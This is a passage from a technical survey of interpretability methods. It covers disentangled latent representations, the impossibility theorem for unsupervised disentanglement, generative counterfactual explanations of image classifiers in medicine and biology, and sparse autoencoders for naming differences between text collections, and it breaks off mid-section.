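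The first, *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016), builds on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which have no encoder. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as real. This training does not give any single input coordinate a meaning of its own. *InfoGAN* therefore reserves a few of the generator's inputs as a code and adds a network that tries to recover the code from the image. Training rewards the generator when the recovery succeeds, so the generator has to make the code visible in the image. The reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and image, which is the amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the code.

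For MNIST, the researchers used one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. Changing the ten-valued code mostly changed which digit was generated. Once they had matched each value to a digit, this code classified the images with an error rate of 5 percent. One continuous code changed the digit's rotation and the other its width. Training used no labels, but the researchers chose ten values knowing that there are ten digits.

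*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) made a smaller change to the variational autoencoder. It multiplied the KL term by a number β greater than 1, which penalizes information in the code more heavily. On photographs of celebrities, the standard autoencoder had a coordinate that turned the head but also changed the person's expression, glasses and apparent gender. With β set to 250, the model separated the direction of the head from the expression. On images of chairs, it learned coordinates for width and leg style without labels. The heavier penalty also causes a loss of fine detail in the reconstructed images.

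### Rotated axes and identical images

However well these methods work on a particular dataset, the images alone cannot determine the coordinates. Suppose that slant s and thickness t are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution. Turn the axes by 45 degrees and define

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2

Both new coordinates have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so they too are independent and standard normal. A second decoder can take u and v, work out s and t from them, and draw the digit exactly as the first decoder would. The two models then produce the same images with the same probabilities. But a sweep of u from −3 to 3, with v held at 0, moves slant and thickness together from −2.12 to 2.12, so the digit gets thicker as its slant increases. More images would not help to choose between the models, just as more predictions would not make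 the cosines between products in a recommender system any less arbitrary.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. Take two or more independent factors z with any probability density of the form

p(z) = p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(z_d)

Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere. Changing any single factor therefore changes all the new coordinates. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change. If slant and thickness were spread evenly over a square, for example, a 45-degree rotation would turn the square into a diamond, but other functions mix the two factors and keep the even spread over the square.

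A method trained only on images cannot distinguish the model with factors z from the model with factors f(z). If its coordinates match the factors of one model, they are entangled with respect to the factors of the other. Statisticians already knew a related result for independent component analysis, which Yamagiwa and colleagues used to find readable axes for word vectors. Independent component analysis can recover independent sources from a linear mixture if the sources are not normally distributed, but in general it cannot recover them from a nonlinear mixture. A decoder's images are a highly nonlinear mixture of slant and thickness.

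### An experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem does not rule out that existing methods happen to learn the right coordinates. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the variational autoencoder, including β-VAE, on seven datasets with six penalty strengths. For each combination they used 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the random draws in training, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates. The datasets showed simple shapes, cars and other objects whose true factors were recorded, so the researchers could score each model with six measures of disentanglement.

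The choice of method accounted for 37 percent of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41 percent. Because of the seed, a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

No score that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, reliably identified the lucky runs. Good settings did not transfer well either. On the same dataset and measure, settings that had scored best with one seed did at least as well with a new seed as a randomly chosen model in 80.7 percent of trials. The figure fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent when the measure changed too. Locatello and colleagues fixed the range of settings in advance, so some methods might do better with settings outside it.

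A published sweep with a clean slant coordinate may come from one favourable run. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β with a few labels or, where there are none, by looking at the sweeps. Keeping the run that looks cleanest is therefore a form of supervision. This is harmless when illustrating a known factor, but it is a problem when the coordinates are supposed to reveal unknown factors, because there is then no good way to recognise the right run.

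### Replies to the impossibility theorem

One reply is that real models have built-in tendencies, called inductive biases, to learn some representations rather than others that fit the data equally well. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that even infinite data would not identify the true factors in general, but notes that these biases may lead some models to them.

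Burgess and colleagues suggest that β-VAE's bias arises because its encoder sets a separate spread σ for each coordinate but cannot represent correlations between coordinates. Suppose an image determines slant to within σ = 0.1 and thickness only to within σ = 0.5. The remaining uncertainty in the rotated coordinates u and v then has a correlation of −0.92, which the encoder cannot represent. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, this limitation lowers the standard training objective by about 0.96 per image, so training favours the unrotated axes.

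This bias works only if the factors need different precision. To see how a model would divide its capacity, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of a set of simple shapes and gradually let it pass on more information. The model first used all its capacity for position, then added size, and later shape and rotation. This supports their explanation for factors that differ in importance. But the model always gave horizontal and vertical position equal capacity, so the explanation doesn't show why a coordinate would match horizontal position instead of a diagonal.

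*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) introduces another such bias by adding a term to β-VAE that controls both the amount of information and how it is distributed across coordinates. A better bias can make the right coordinates more likely, but only for data that fit the bias, so it does not contradict the theorem.

The other main reply is to provide a little more information than the images alone, as Locatello and colleagues themselves recommend. Pairs of images with the same thickness but different slant can be used to detect the rotated model. Moving from s = 0 to s = 1 with t fixed at 1 changes both u, from 0.71 to 1.41, and v, from −0.71 to 0, although only one factor has changed. Successive video frames can serve a similar purpose, since usually only a few things change from one frame to the next.

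Even knowing only which group an image came from can be enough to identify the original axes. Suppose pupils at one school vary more in slant than those at another, with a variance of 4 instead of 1, while thickness has a variance of 1 at both. At the first school, u and v have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent. Among all rotations, only the original axes, apart from their order and sign, give independent coordinates at both schools. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) proved a nonlinear version of this for signals whose statistics change over time, and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to variational autoencoders. These proofs assume that the groups differ in enough ways, which researchers can seldom verify for the unknown factors of a real dataset.

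### Factors that change a classifier's answer

A classifier's outputs can also serve as the extra information. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) trained a network that distinguished 3s from 8s with 99.6 percent accuracy, then trained a variational autoencoder to explain it. They wanted to separate variation that changes the classifier's output from variation that does not, so they did not need every coordinate to match a named factor.

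They divided the code into causal factors α and other factors, and trained the autoencoder to maximise

I(α; Y) + λ × D

Here Y is the class that the classifier assigns to a generated image, and I(α; Y) is the mutual information between the causal factors and that class. D is the autoencoder's usual objective, which keeps the images realistic, and λ sets its weight.

If the classifier labels half the images 3 and half 8, the uncertainty about Y is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that for any fixed value of α, the classifier gives 95 percent of images the same label as the other factors vary. The remaining uncertainty is 0.20, so I(α; Y) is 0.49. If α controlled only slant, and slant did not affect the classifier's output, fixing α would leave the labels evenly split and I(α; Y) would be zero. Training therefore moves whatever the classifier uses into α. It also leaves the other factors little influence,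 because they can affect only the uncertainty that remains when α is fixed.

Mutual information usually measures only association, but here it measures a causal effect because the program sets the factors itself, draws them independently and passes the resulting images to the classifier. In each training step, the program draws 100 values of α, combines each with 25 draws of the other factors, and averages the classifier's outputs.

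To choose the number of factors, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first trained with D alone and added factors until the fit stopped improving, at eight. They then converted factors into causal ones until I(α; Y) stopped rising, which required only one. Sweeping this causal factor turned a 3 into an 8 and changed the classification, but preserved the digit's slant and thickness. Sweeping the other seven changed stylistic features like these without changing the classification. With a similar classifier for 1s, 4s and 9s, a sweep closed the open top of a 4 into the loop of a 9 while the stem stayed in place.

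Methods that highlight important pixels cannot separate a loop from its thickness, because the same pixels show both. Digits are also an easy case to judge, since every reader knows what distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Researchers have applied related methods to medical images, where not every reader knows which differences matter.

### Testing the factors by removing them

Sweeps of a few digits might be unrepresentative, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran a quantitative test on a harder task, explaining a classifier that sorts small images of clothing into T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2 percent accuracy. Their explanation used two causal factors and four others. They encoded each validation image, replaced one factor with a random draw from the standard normal distribution, decoded the result and gave it to the classifier. Replacing a causal factor reduced accuracy significantly, while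 replacing any other factor had a negligible effect.

They also measured the classifier's accuracy on images that they had encoded and decoded without replacing anything. This control matters because the autoencoder blurs images, and the blur alone could cause mistakes.

The two causal factors had 1.03 nats of mutual information with the classifier's answer, close to the maximum of log 3 (1.10). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues derive from this that someone who knew only these factors could predict the classifier's answer with less than 5 percent error. This guarantee applies to generated images. If the classifier also used a fine texture that the autoencoder could not draw, neither the sweeps nor the bound would show it.

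The impossibility theorem still limits how far one can interpret the individual factors. The classifier's answers separate α from the other seven factors, since mixing the loop with slant would make α less informative. They do not separate slant from thickness within those seven, because neither affects the answer. They also do not separate the two causal factors for clothing from each other, because the objective uses only their joint information. The division into relevant and irrelevant variation is therefore better supported than any name for a single factor within either group.

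### Variation within a class that causes mistakes

A digit's style can affect a classifier even when it should not. In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) looked for the changes that make a digit classifier fail. They blurred half of MNIST and added noise to it, then trained StyleGAN2, a GAN with an unusually well-separated latent space, on the result. For each latent coordinate, they computed how strongly a small change lowers the classifier's score for the correct digit. Starting from an average digit, they then moved along one of the top ten coordinates until the score fell to 0.5.

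Three of these coordinates added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. The researchers chose these labels after looking at the images. As a check, they compared the images that the classifier got right with those it got wrong. The two groups differed clearly on the three most influential coordinates but not visibly on three random ones. The method also showed that the classifier had more trouble with degraded 3s and 9s than with degraded 0s and 7s.

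However, a 3 may eventually stop being a 3 as it is deformed. The program still counts it as a 3 because it started as one, so a person has to look at the image to decide whether the classifier has made a mistake.

### Classifiers that model each class

An ordinary classifier computes the probability of each class given the image, and these probabilities must add up to 1. A generative classifier computes how probable the image is under each class, p(image | class), and chooses the class with the highest value. If an image fits 3 and 8 equally well, an ordinary classifier can only give the two classes equal probabilities. A generative classifier also shows whether the image fits both classes well, like a 3 whose loops almost close, or neither, like a photograph of a shoe.

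Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built one for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their network turns each image into a point in latent space, and every step is reversible. Each class has a centre in that space, with its images spread around it in a normal distribution of variance 1. If two classes are equally common, the decision between them depends only on the distances d₁ and d₂ from the image to their centres:

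log ( p(class 1 | image) / p(class 2 | image) ) = (d₂² − d₁²)/2

In a latent space with two coordinates, an image at distances 1 and 3 from the two classes has log-odds of (9 − 1)/2 = 4 in favor of the first class, which is a probability of 98 percent. An image at distances 11 and 11.36 gets the same 98 percent, but it is far from both classes, so the answer deserves little trust. Because the classifier makes its decision from these distances, a plot of them explains the decision without a second model, whereas the sweeps for the 3s and 8s require one.

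The positions of the centres also show which classes the model represents as similar. The centres for *tabby cat* and *tiger cat* are so close that the model's expected uncertainty between the two is about 20 percent.

These advantages come with some loss of accuracy. Mackowiak and colleagues varied how much training emphasised modelling the images over separating the classes. Their classifiers were 67.3 to 76.3 percent accurate, compared with 77.4 percent for ResNet-50, a standard classifier of similar design. They also tested whether the models could detect images spoiled by noise, blur or bad weather, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. A version with 71.7 percent accuracy scored 73.6, while the most accurate version scored 44.2. Training that concentrated on separating the classes thus removed the model's ability to detect images that fit none of them.

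## Generated faces, retinas and cells that show what a classifier uses

For some classifiers, unlike those for handwritten digits, nobody knows in advance what distinguishes the classes. For example, a network can tell a person's sex fairly reliably from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors do not learn to do. Researchers generate pairs of images that differ in one respect and compare the network's outputs to find out what it responds to.

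The edited image in such a pair is a counterfactual. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, define a counterfactual of an image X as an image X′ that is as close as possible to X, that the classifier puts in a different class y′, and that looks like a realistic member of that class. The simplest way to search for one is to minimise

L(C(X′), y′) + λ × d(X, X′)

where C(X′) is the classifier's output, L is large when that output is far from y′, d is the distance between the two images, and λ sets the weight on closeness. The same formula also produces adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool the classifier but mean nothing to a person. When Theobald and colleagues searched among the pixels for a way to turn a handwritten 5 into a 1, they got a noisy image that resembled no digit. Searching the latent space of a variational autoencoder gave cleaner images,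 but one of them was an arbitrary symbol that the classifier took for a 1 with at least 99 percent confidence.

### How StylEx finds attributes

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, tried to avoid such images by training a generator to explain one classifier. Their system, StylEx, uses StyleGAN2, the same kind of GAN that Le Coz and colleagues used for digits. Several thousand numbers, called style coordinates, adjust the generator's layers, and many of them each control a single visible feature of the image.

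In training, an encoder turns an image x into a code. The generator receives this code together with the classifier's output for x, and draws a copy x′. The classifier itself stays fixed. The program adjusts the encoder and the generator to reduce a sum of four losses. One is the usual GAN loss, one keeps the generator's response to its input smooth, and one measures how far the copy differs from the original. The fourth brings in the classifier:

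KL( C(x′) ‖ C(x) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's outputs for the copy and for the original. Suppose the classifier gives a retina a 90 percent probability of disease, but gives only 10 percent to a copy that leaves out a few tiny deposits. The copy may differ from the original in very few pixels, but its loss is 1.76, compared with zero for a perfect copy. The generator therefore has to learn to draw the deposits.

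A search then looks for the coordinates that matter. To explain what makes an image a dog, the program takes images that the classifier calls cats, moves each coordinate up and down, and records how much the score for *dog* rises. It picks the coordinate with the highest average rise, drops the images for which that coordinate had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest. It discards any coordinate that raises the score in both directions. With made-up numbers for four cats, the first round might give:

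| | cat 1 | cat 2 | cat 3 | cat 4 | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ear shape** | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| **eye shape** | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.45 |
| **open mouth** | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The program picks ear shape. If a rise of more than 1 counts as large, it then drops the first two cats. On the remaining two, the average rise is 0.1 for eye shape and 2.0 for the open mouth, so the program picks the mouth next and the search ends. This method keeps the list short and varied, but it can leave out an attribute that the classifier responds to strongly, such as eye shape here.

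### Flipped decisions and user studies

To test whether the attributes were enough to explain the classifier's decisions, the StylEx team changed up to ten coordinates in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images and counted how often the decision changed. They ran the same search on a generator trained without the classifier, which makes a good control.

| Classifier | StylEx | Generator trained without the classifier |
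|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Retinas with or without diabetic macular oedema | 100% | 0% |

For faces, an ordinary generator did about as well. For retinas it was useless, because it drew only healthy eyes, so changing its coordinates could not make the disease appear. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes were usually too few to flip the classifier's decision, but 40 changes flipped 94 percent of decisions.

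Two user studies tested whether people could recognise the attributes. In one, participants saw two animations of the same attribute and picked which of two others showed it too, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. They were right 98 percent of the time for perceived age, 96 percent for perceived gender, 93 percent for cats and dogs, and 92 percent for leaves. For attributes chosen by an earlier method, which selects the style coordinates that differ most between the classes, they were right between 65 and 91 percent of the time. In the other study, participants described each attribute in one to four words. All of them used the word "glasses" to describe the strongest attribute of the age classifier.

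*Explaining in Style* states that its attributes show what a classifier has learned, including any bias from its training images, and that they need not affect the true label. Changing someone's glasses, for example, does not change their age. The user studies leave out the retinas, which ordinary participants would not have had the words to describe.

### An expert panel on eyes and chest X-rays

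A larger group at Google, again led by Oran Lang, applied the method to medicine in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023). They trained StylEx on eight classifiers for photographs of the retina, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. Doctors can do some of the classifiers' tasks, such as spotting a cataract, but not others, such as estimating blood sugar from a picture of the eye.

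Each generator had 5,952 style coordinates. Lang and colleagues discarded the 2,048 in the first two layers, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes, and moved each of the others by four standard deviations. They kept a coordinate if it changed the classifier's probability by more than 0.15 in enough of the images, and set that cutoff by hand to leave about ten coordinates per classifier. After a further check for consistent effects, 42 attributes remained across the eight tasks. The panel had time for only 15, so one specialist in each field selected attributes that were clear, realistic and different from one another.

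The panel included medical specialists, engineers, epidemiologists and an expert on how people use technology. The doctors first described what changed in the images. The social scientists read these notes and added their own, and everyone then reviewed the notes independently before a joint discussion. Their conclusions about the 15 attributes were roughly these:

| Prediction that rose | Change in the image | Interpretation |
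|---|---|---|
| Cataract | spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflection from the retina | known |
| Smoker | wider retinal veins | known |
| High blood pressure | narrower retinal arteries | known |
| Low haemoglobin | fainter blood vessels on the white of the eye | known |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | larger left ventricle; wider centre of the chest | known |
| High blood sugar | paler edge of the eyelid | possibly new |
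| Male sex | more visible blood vessels behind the retina | possibly new |
| Low haemoglobin | thicker eyeliner | likely artefact |
| High blood sugar | thinner pale ring around the cornea | likely artefact |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | darker image | likely artefact |
| Black race | lower collarbones; smaller upper lungs | likely artefact |
| Black race | more conspicuous bones | unresolved |

The known signs are positive controls. If the method had failed to find the spokes of a cataract, its finding about the paler eyelid would not be trustworthy. Seven of the 15 attributes were known signs, but that proportion is not a success rate, because the specialists chose the attributes partly for being clear and plausible. Lang and colleagues also mention attributes that the experts could see but could not describe or make sense of.

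The evidence for the two possible discoveries is weak. Some studies have found that a disease of the oil glands in the eyelid is more common in people with diabetes, which might explain the paler edge. But every patient in this dataset had diabetes, so the classifier was separating badly controlled from better controlled diabetes. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was only 0.70, and the team had aimed for classifiers above about 0.8. The result for the vessels behind the retina contradicts earlier research on sex differences. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or in the pigmentation of the retina.

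The team could check some of the suspected artefacts against the data. They had also trained the haemoglobin classifier to predict sex and age, and found that thicker eyeliner also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Women have lower haemoglobin on average and wear more eyeliner. The edited images therefore correctly show what the classifier uses and reflect a real pattern in the dataset, but eyeliner has no bearing on anaemia.

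A thicker ring around the cornea lowered the prediction. The doctors had expected the opposite, because the ring and high blood sugar both become more common with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, which leaves a comparatively healthy group of older people. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age were consistent with this explanation.

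The darker X-rays probably reflect where the images were taken, since portable bedside machines produce more variable exposure and patients X-rayed at the bedside are sicker. The paper is inconsistent about this attribute, describing overexposed, darker images in its results but referring to underexposure in its abstract.

The classifier associated Black race with lower collarbones, which was harder to explain. Bedside X-rays usually pass through the patient from front to back (AP) and tend to show higher collarbones than standard ones, which pass from back to front. Black Americans are hospitalised more often, so the panel expected more AP images and higher collarbones among them. In this dataset, though, only 68.9 percent of the images of Black patients were AP, compared with 75.9 percent for white patients. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title, present this difference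 as a check that agrees with the attribute.

It agrees in direction but explains very little of the classifier's success. Based on the image counts in the study, guessing race from the type of X-ray alone would give an AUC of about 0.53, while the classifier reached 0.96. The classifier must rely mostly on something else, perhaps the bones. Bone density differs on average between racial groups, but the panel would not call this a biological difference, because nutrition and environment also affect bones and the dataset records neither.

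### DiffEx on faces and treated cells

Biologists have a similar problem when a network can easily separate microscope images of treated and untreated cells, but they struggle to see any difference themselves. *DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) adapts StylEx to this problem, using a diffusion model instead of a GAN.

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to an image. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Diffusion models train more stably than GANs and produce more varied images, but they have no short, editable code for each image. Bourou and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to condense each image into a code, appended the classifier's score, and used the result to guide the diffusion model. As in StylEx, an extra loss keeps the classifier's output for the generated copy close to its output for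 the original.

StylEx searches coordinates that the generator already has, whereas DiffEx learns its directions. For each direction k, a small network reads an image's code z and proposes a step vₖ(z) of length 1, so that the edited code is

z + α × vₖ(z)

where α is the size of the edit. A second network turns codes into features. Let f(i, k) be the change in these features when image i moves along direction k. Training then minimises

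−log ( Σ exp(sim(f(i, k), f(j, k))/τ) / Σ exp(sim(f(i, k), f(j, l))/τ) )

Here "sim" measures similarity and τ is a constant. The upper sum runs over all other images j, and the lower one over all images j and all other directions l. The loss is low if a direction changes every image in much the same way, but differently from how the other directions change them. A direction that shortened the hair in one photograph and added glasses in another would have a high loss. Another term penalises correlations between directions.

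Finally, the program ranks the directions by how much they change the classifier's output, again dropping the images it has already explained. Bourou and colleagues trained ten directions for a classifier that separates photographs of men and women. Several altered the face without affecting the decision. The most influential direction shortened women's hair and moved the output towards "male". Another gave men lipstick and other makeup and moved the output towards "female".

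They then studied breast cancer cells treated with a high dose of Latrunculin B, a drug that stops the protein actin from forming filaments. This dose causes obvious damage. Cells die, and nuclei and the cytoplasm around them disappear. One direction removed the cytoplasm and all but one nucleus. Another removed most of the cytoplasm but left several nuclei. A third moved the nuclei closer together and weakened the red channel, which marks actin.

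The harder case was a set of cells treated with nocodazole, which scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure that packages proteins. The scattering is difficult to see in the original photographs. In the generated pairs, the Golgi spread out when the program shifted a cell's image towards "treated" and gathered when it shifted the image the other way. Every direction the program found produced this same change. Bourou and colleagues suggest that the images, which have only two colour channels, may contain too little else to vary. Their training method may also contribute, because it compares features computed from the codes, and two codes can differ while their images look alike.

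To confirm the effect, they used CellProfiler, a standard program for analysing cells, to measure the area of the Golgi in real images of both groups, and found a difference. According to the caption, the treated cells have the larger area, as one would expect from scattering, but according to the main text, the untreated cells do.

They also compared DiffEx with GCD, a method that finds a direction from a single image and does not use the classifier in training. On faces, GCD changed the classifier's answer more strongly but altered several features at once. On the cells, it found no usable explanation. This is some evidence that the extra training helps. But biologists already knew about both drug effects, so DiffEx has so far passed positive controls and has not found an effect they had missed.

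### Checking the edits

A name such as "shorter hair" implies that only one thing changed. That is clearly too simple for the cell images, where the first direction for Latrunculin B removed both cytoplasm and nuclei, and the classifier might have reacted to either. The Golgi measurement shows that the real groups differ, but it does not settle such questions, because it was not made on the edited images and an edit could change something else along with the Golgi.

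*CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) starts with a change that a researcher requests, such as larger nuclei, more immune cells or a darker stain, instead of searching for whatever changes a classifier's answer. Its diffusion model, trained on 1.4 million pieces of stained breast tissue from 1,114 patients, draws the tissue with and without the change from the same starting noise. Cell-detection programs check whether the change appears in the result before the pair goes to the classifier under study.

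One of these programs, CellViT++, also supplied the training labels and picks the best of eight candidate images, so agreement with it is weak evidence. Singhal and Rai therefore add measurements from two other programs. In their tests, measurements of the nuclei's shape and colour rose and fell with the requested values. The selected images still differed more from real tissue than two sets of real tissue differed from each other, scoring 36.7 versus 16.4 on a common measure of the distance between sets of images.

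This allows a comparison of how strongly the biology and the stain, which differs between laboratories, affect a classifier's output. *WBCAtt+* (2026) similarly edits the size of white blood cells and the share the nucleus takes up, as a first demonstration of where a classifier's boundary between two cell types lies. Such requests can only test features that somebody has thought of. Nobody would have requested thicker eyeliner, so a search like StylEx's is still needed to find unexpected features.

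A generator may also be unable to draw the relevant feature. The retinas show how completely a generator can fail at this, and that counting flipped decisions will reveal the failure. In a related check in DiffEx, classifiers labelled the generated copies with 95 to 100 percent accuracy, which Bourou and colleagues take as a sign that the copies contain no adversarial patterns. But training rewarded the generator for preserving the same classifier's output, so it could also have rewarded a faint pattern that only that classifier responds to. A second classifier, trained separately on the same task, would provide a better test.

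An earlier medical generator, *medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022), gives a reason for caution. It uses one code for a patient's anatomy and another for the signs of disease, so setting the second code to zero produces a healthy version of the same chest. The COVID-19 classifier labelled about 75 percent of real X-rays correctly, but its output matched the intended label for 93.7 percent of the generated ones. For brain tumours, the figures were 85.2 and 99.2 percent. The generated images are therefore clearer cases than real ones by the classifier's standards. They illustrate what the classifier labels as COVID-19, and it mislabels about a quarter of real X-rays.

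Correlations in the dataset are harder to rule out, since even a perfect edit of a feature that the classifier uses can mislead a doctor. The medical panel found several by combining expert knowledge with simple counts, and Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for the two types of X-ray. To check the paler eyelid, researchers would have to measure eyelids in new patients, preferably from a different clinic, and allow for age, sex and makeup. Lang and colleagues leave this to later studies and stress that their method produces hypotheses and does not establish causes.

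### The range within one category

All these methods explain a decision between classes, so they leave out variation that does not affect it. For example, a classifier for cats and dogs may not use fur colour, and StylEx would then omit it, although it is one of the most obvious differences between cats. Showing the range of variation within a category requires a method without a classifier.

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, start from a text prompt such as "picture of a monster" and a diffusion model that turns text into images. They generate about 5,000 images from the prompt and embed each with CLIP, a network that places images and texts in one space. Principal component analysis of these embeddings then gives a list of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, strongest first. For each direction, the program trains a small add-on to the diffusion model, a slider, by minimising

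1 − cos(Δ, vᵢ)

where Δ is the change in an image's embedding when the slider is on. If the monsters vary mainly in how furry they are, the first slider should make any monster furrier. The directions have no names, so Gandikota and colleagues showed pairs of images to a language model and had it suggest labels.

Some prompts produce much more variety than others. The fiftieth component for "person" was about as large as the twentieth for "waterfalls". The team also compared 64 sliders for artists' styles with enthusiasts' hand-compiled list of 4,388 artists whose work the model can imitate. Participants judged images made with random sliders more diverse than those made with the artists' names in 54 percent of comparisons, close to an even split, and more useful in 63 percent.

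With three random sliders switched on, the images were also more varied than the model's ordinary output for the same prompt. This variety is welcome to an artist, but it means the sliders show what the model can draw, not how often it does so. The sliders also depend on the embedding. When the team replaced CLIP with a face-recognition network, the sliders for "person" controlled finer details such as age. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may miss styles that were rare in its training data, in which case no slider can represent them. The sliders describe real people or waterfalls only as far as the model's images resemble them.

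Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, also work without a classifier, but they look for what is typical of a labelled group, such as cars of the 1920s or streets in Japan. They train a diffusion model further on the labelled photographs, add noise to each one, and compare how well the model removes it with and without the label:

typicality = error without the label − error with the label

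If the error for a patch of a photograph falls from 0.30 to 0.25 when the model is given the country label "Japan", the patch has a typicality of 0.05. A patch of blue sky probably has the same error with or without the label and so scores zero, however common blue skies are in Japan. The score therefore measures what distinguishes one class from the rest. Siglidis and colleagues then group the 1,000 highest-scoring patches into 32 clusters, which can show variety within a class. The clusters for the 1980s include both the rounded Citroën 2CV and square American cars.

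Other clusters contained running boards on cars of the 1920s, military hats in portraits from the 1940s, and the posts and utility poles of particular countries. Unlike counterfactual images, these patches all come from real photographs, so the diffusion model cannot have generated what they show. When the team in the same study used the original model to turn a French road into a Thai one, it replaced the road with a river and erased the utility poles. After further training on street photographs, it kept the road and the poles.

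Artefacts of data collection can appear even when the patches are real. Some of the most typical elements were marks from the printing and scanning of old photographs, or traces of the software that processes street images. Siglidis and colleagues regard these as failures. But websites for players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street photograph was taken, recommend looking for the same software traces, because they identify the country even when nothing in the street does.

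## Naming the differences between two collections of text

Siglidis and colleagues looked for what distinguishes one group of photographs from the rest. People who work with text often have the same question. A company may want to know, for example, how its new chatbot's answers differ from the old one's. The company can average the embeddings of each set of answers and compute the cosine or distance between the two averages, but this only measures how far apart the sets are. Attribution methods can trace the similarity of two sentences to their words, but they are little help with thousands of answers.

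Suppose 40 percent of the old chatbot's answers offer further help, compared with 10 percent of the new one's. Suppose also that each offer adds the same vector of length 1 to an answer's embedding, and that nothing else differs. The average embeddings of the two sets of answers are then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 apart. A drop of the same size in the use of tables could produce the same distance. If offers of help fell by 30 percentage points while tables rose by 40, and the two features added perpendicular vectors of length 1, the distance would be √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The difference between the averages also has a direction, but that direction mixes the two changes, and its coordinates have no names. To describe the change, one has to split the vectors into parts that have names.

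### From word senses to sparse autoencoders

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, split static word vectors in this way. They extended their theory of text as a random walk to show that the vector of an ambiguous word such as *tie* is roughly an average of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words, weighted by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words of each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained new vectors. With ten such pairs, the invented words' vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the predicted vectors. The similarity stayed above 0.7 even when they had merged about 90 percent of the vocabulary.

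Infinitely many combinations of vectors add up to the vector for *tie*, so the theory alone is not enough to identify the word's senses. Arora and colleagues therefore used sparse coding, which required all words to share about 2,000 vectors, called atoms, and allowed each word at most five. The atoms for *tie* lay near *trousers* and *blouse*, *season* and *teams*, *goalless* and *scoreline*, *wires* and *cables*, and *soprano* and *operatic*. The last one looks like a mistake, as the fifth atom often was. In a test with 200 ambiguous words, the program had to pick a word's true senses from 20 candidates. About 65 percent of its choices were right, and it found 75 percent of the true senses, roughly matching graduate students who were not native English speakers.

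A sparse autoencoder does something similar for the contextual vectors inside a language model. Its encoder turns a vector x into a long list of activations z₁ to z_m, almost all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + constant

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j. The standard training objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

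The activations cannot be negative, so the second term penalises their total. For example, suppose three features of length 1 have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The decoder can rebuild the vector (2, 2) from the first two features with activations of 2 and 2, a total of 4, or from the third alone with an activation of 2.83. Using the third feature alone gives a smaller penalty. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

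Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually show a language model some passages that activate the feature and some that do not, and ask what distinguishes them.

### Comparing texts feature by feature

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this into a toolkit for analysing text. They pass every document through one "reader" model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and use an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, 61,521 of which have names. For each feature, they keep its highest activation in the document. The reader need not have written the documents, because the aim is to explain the data.

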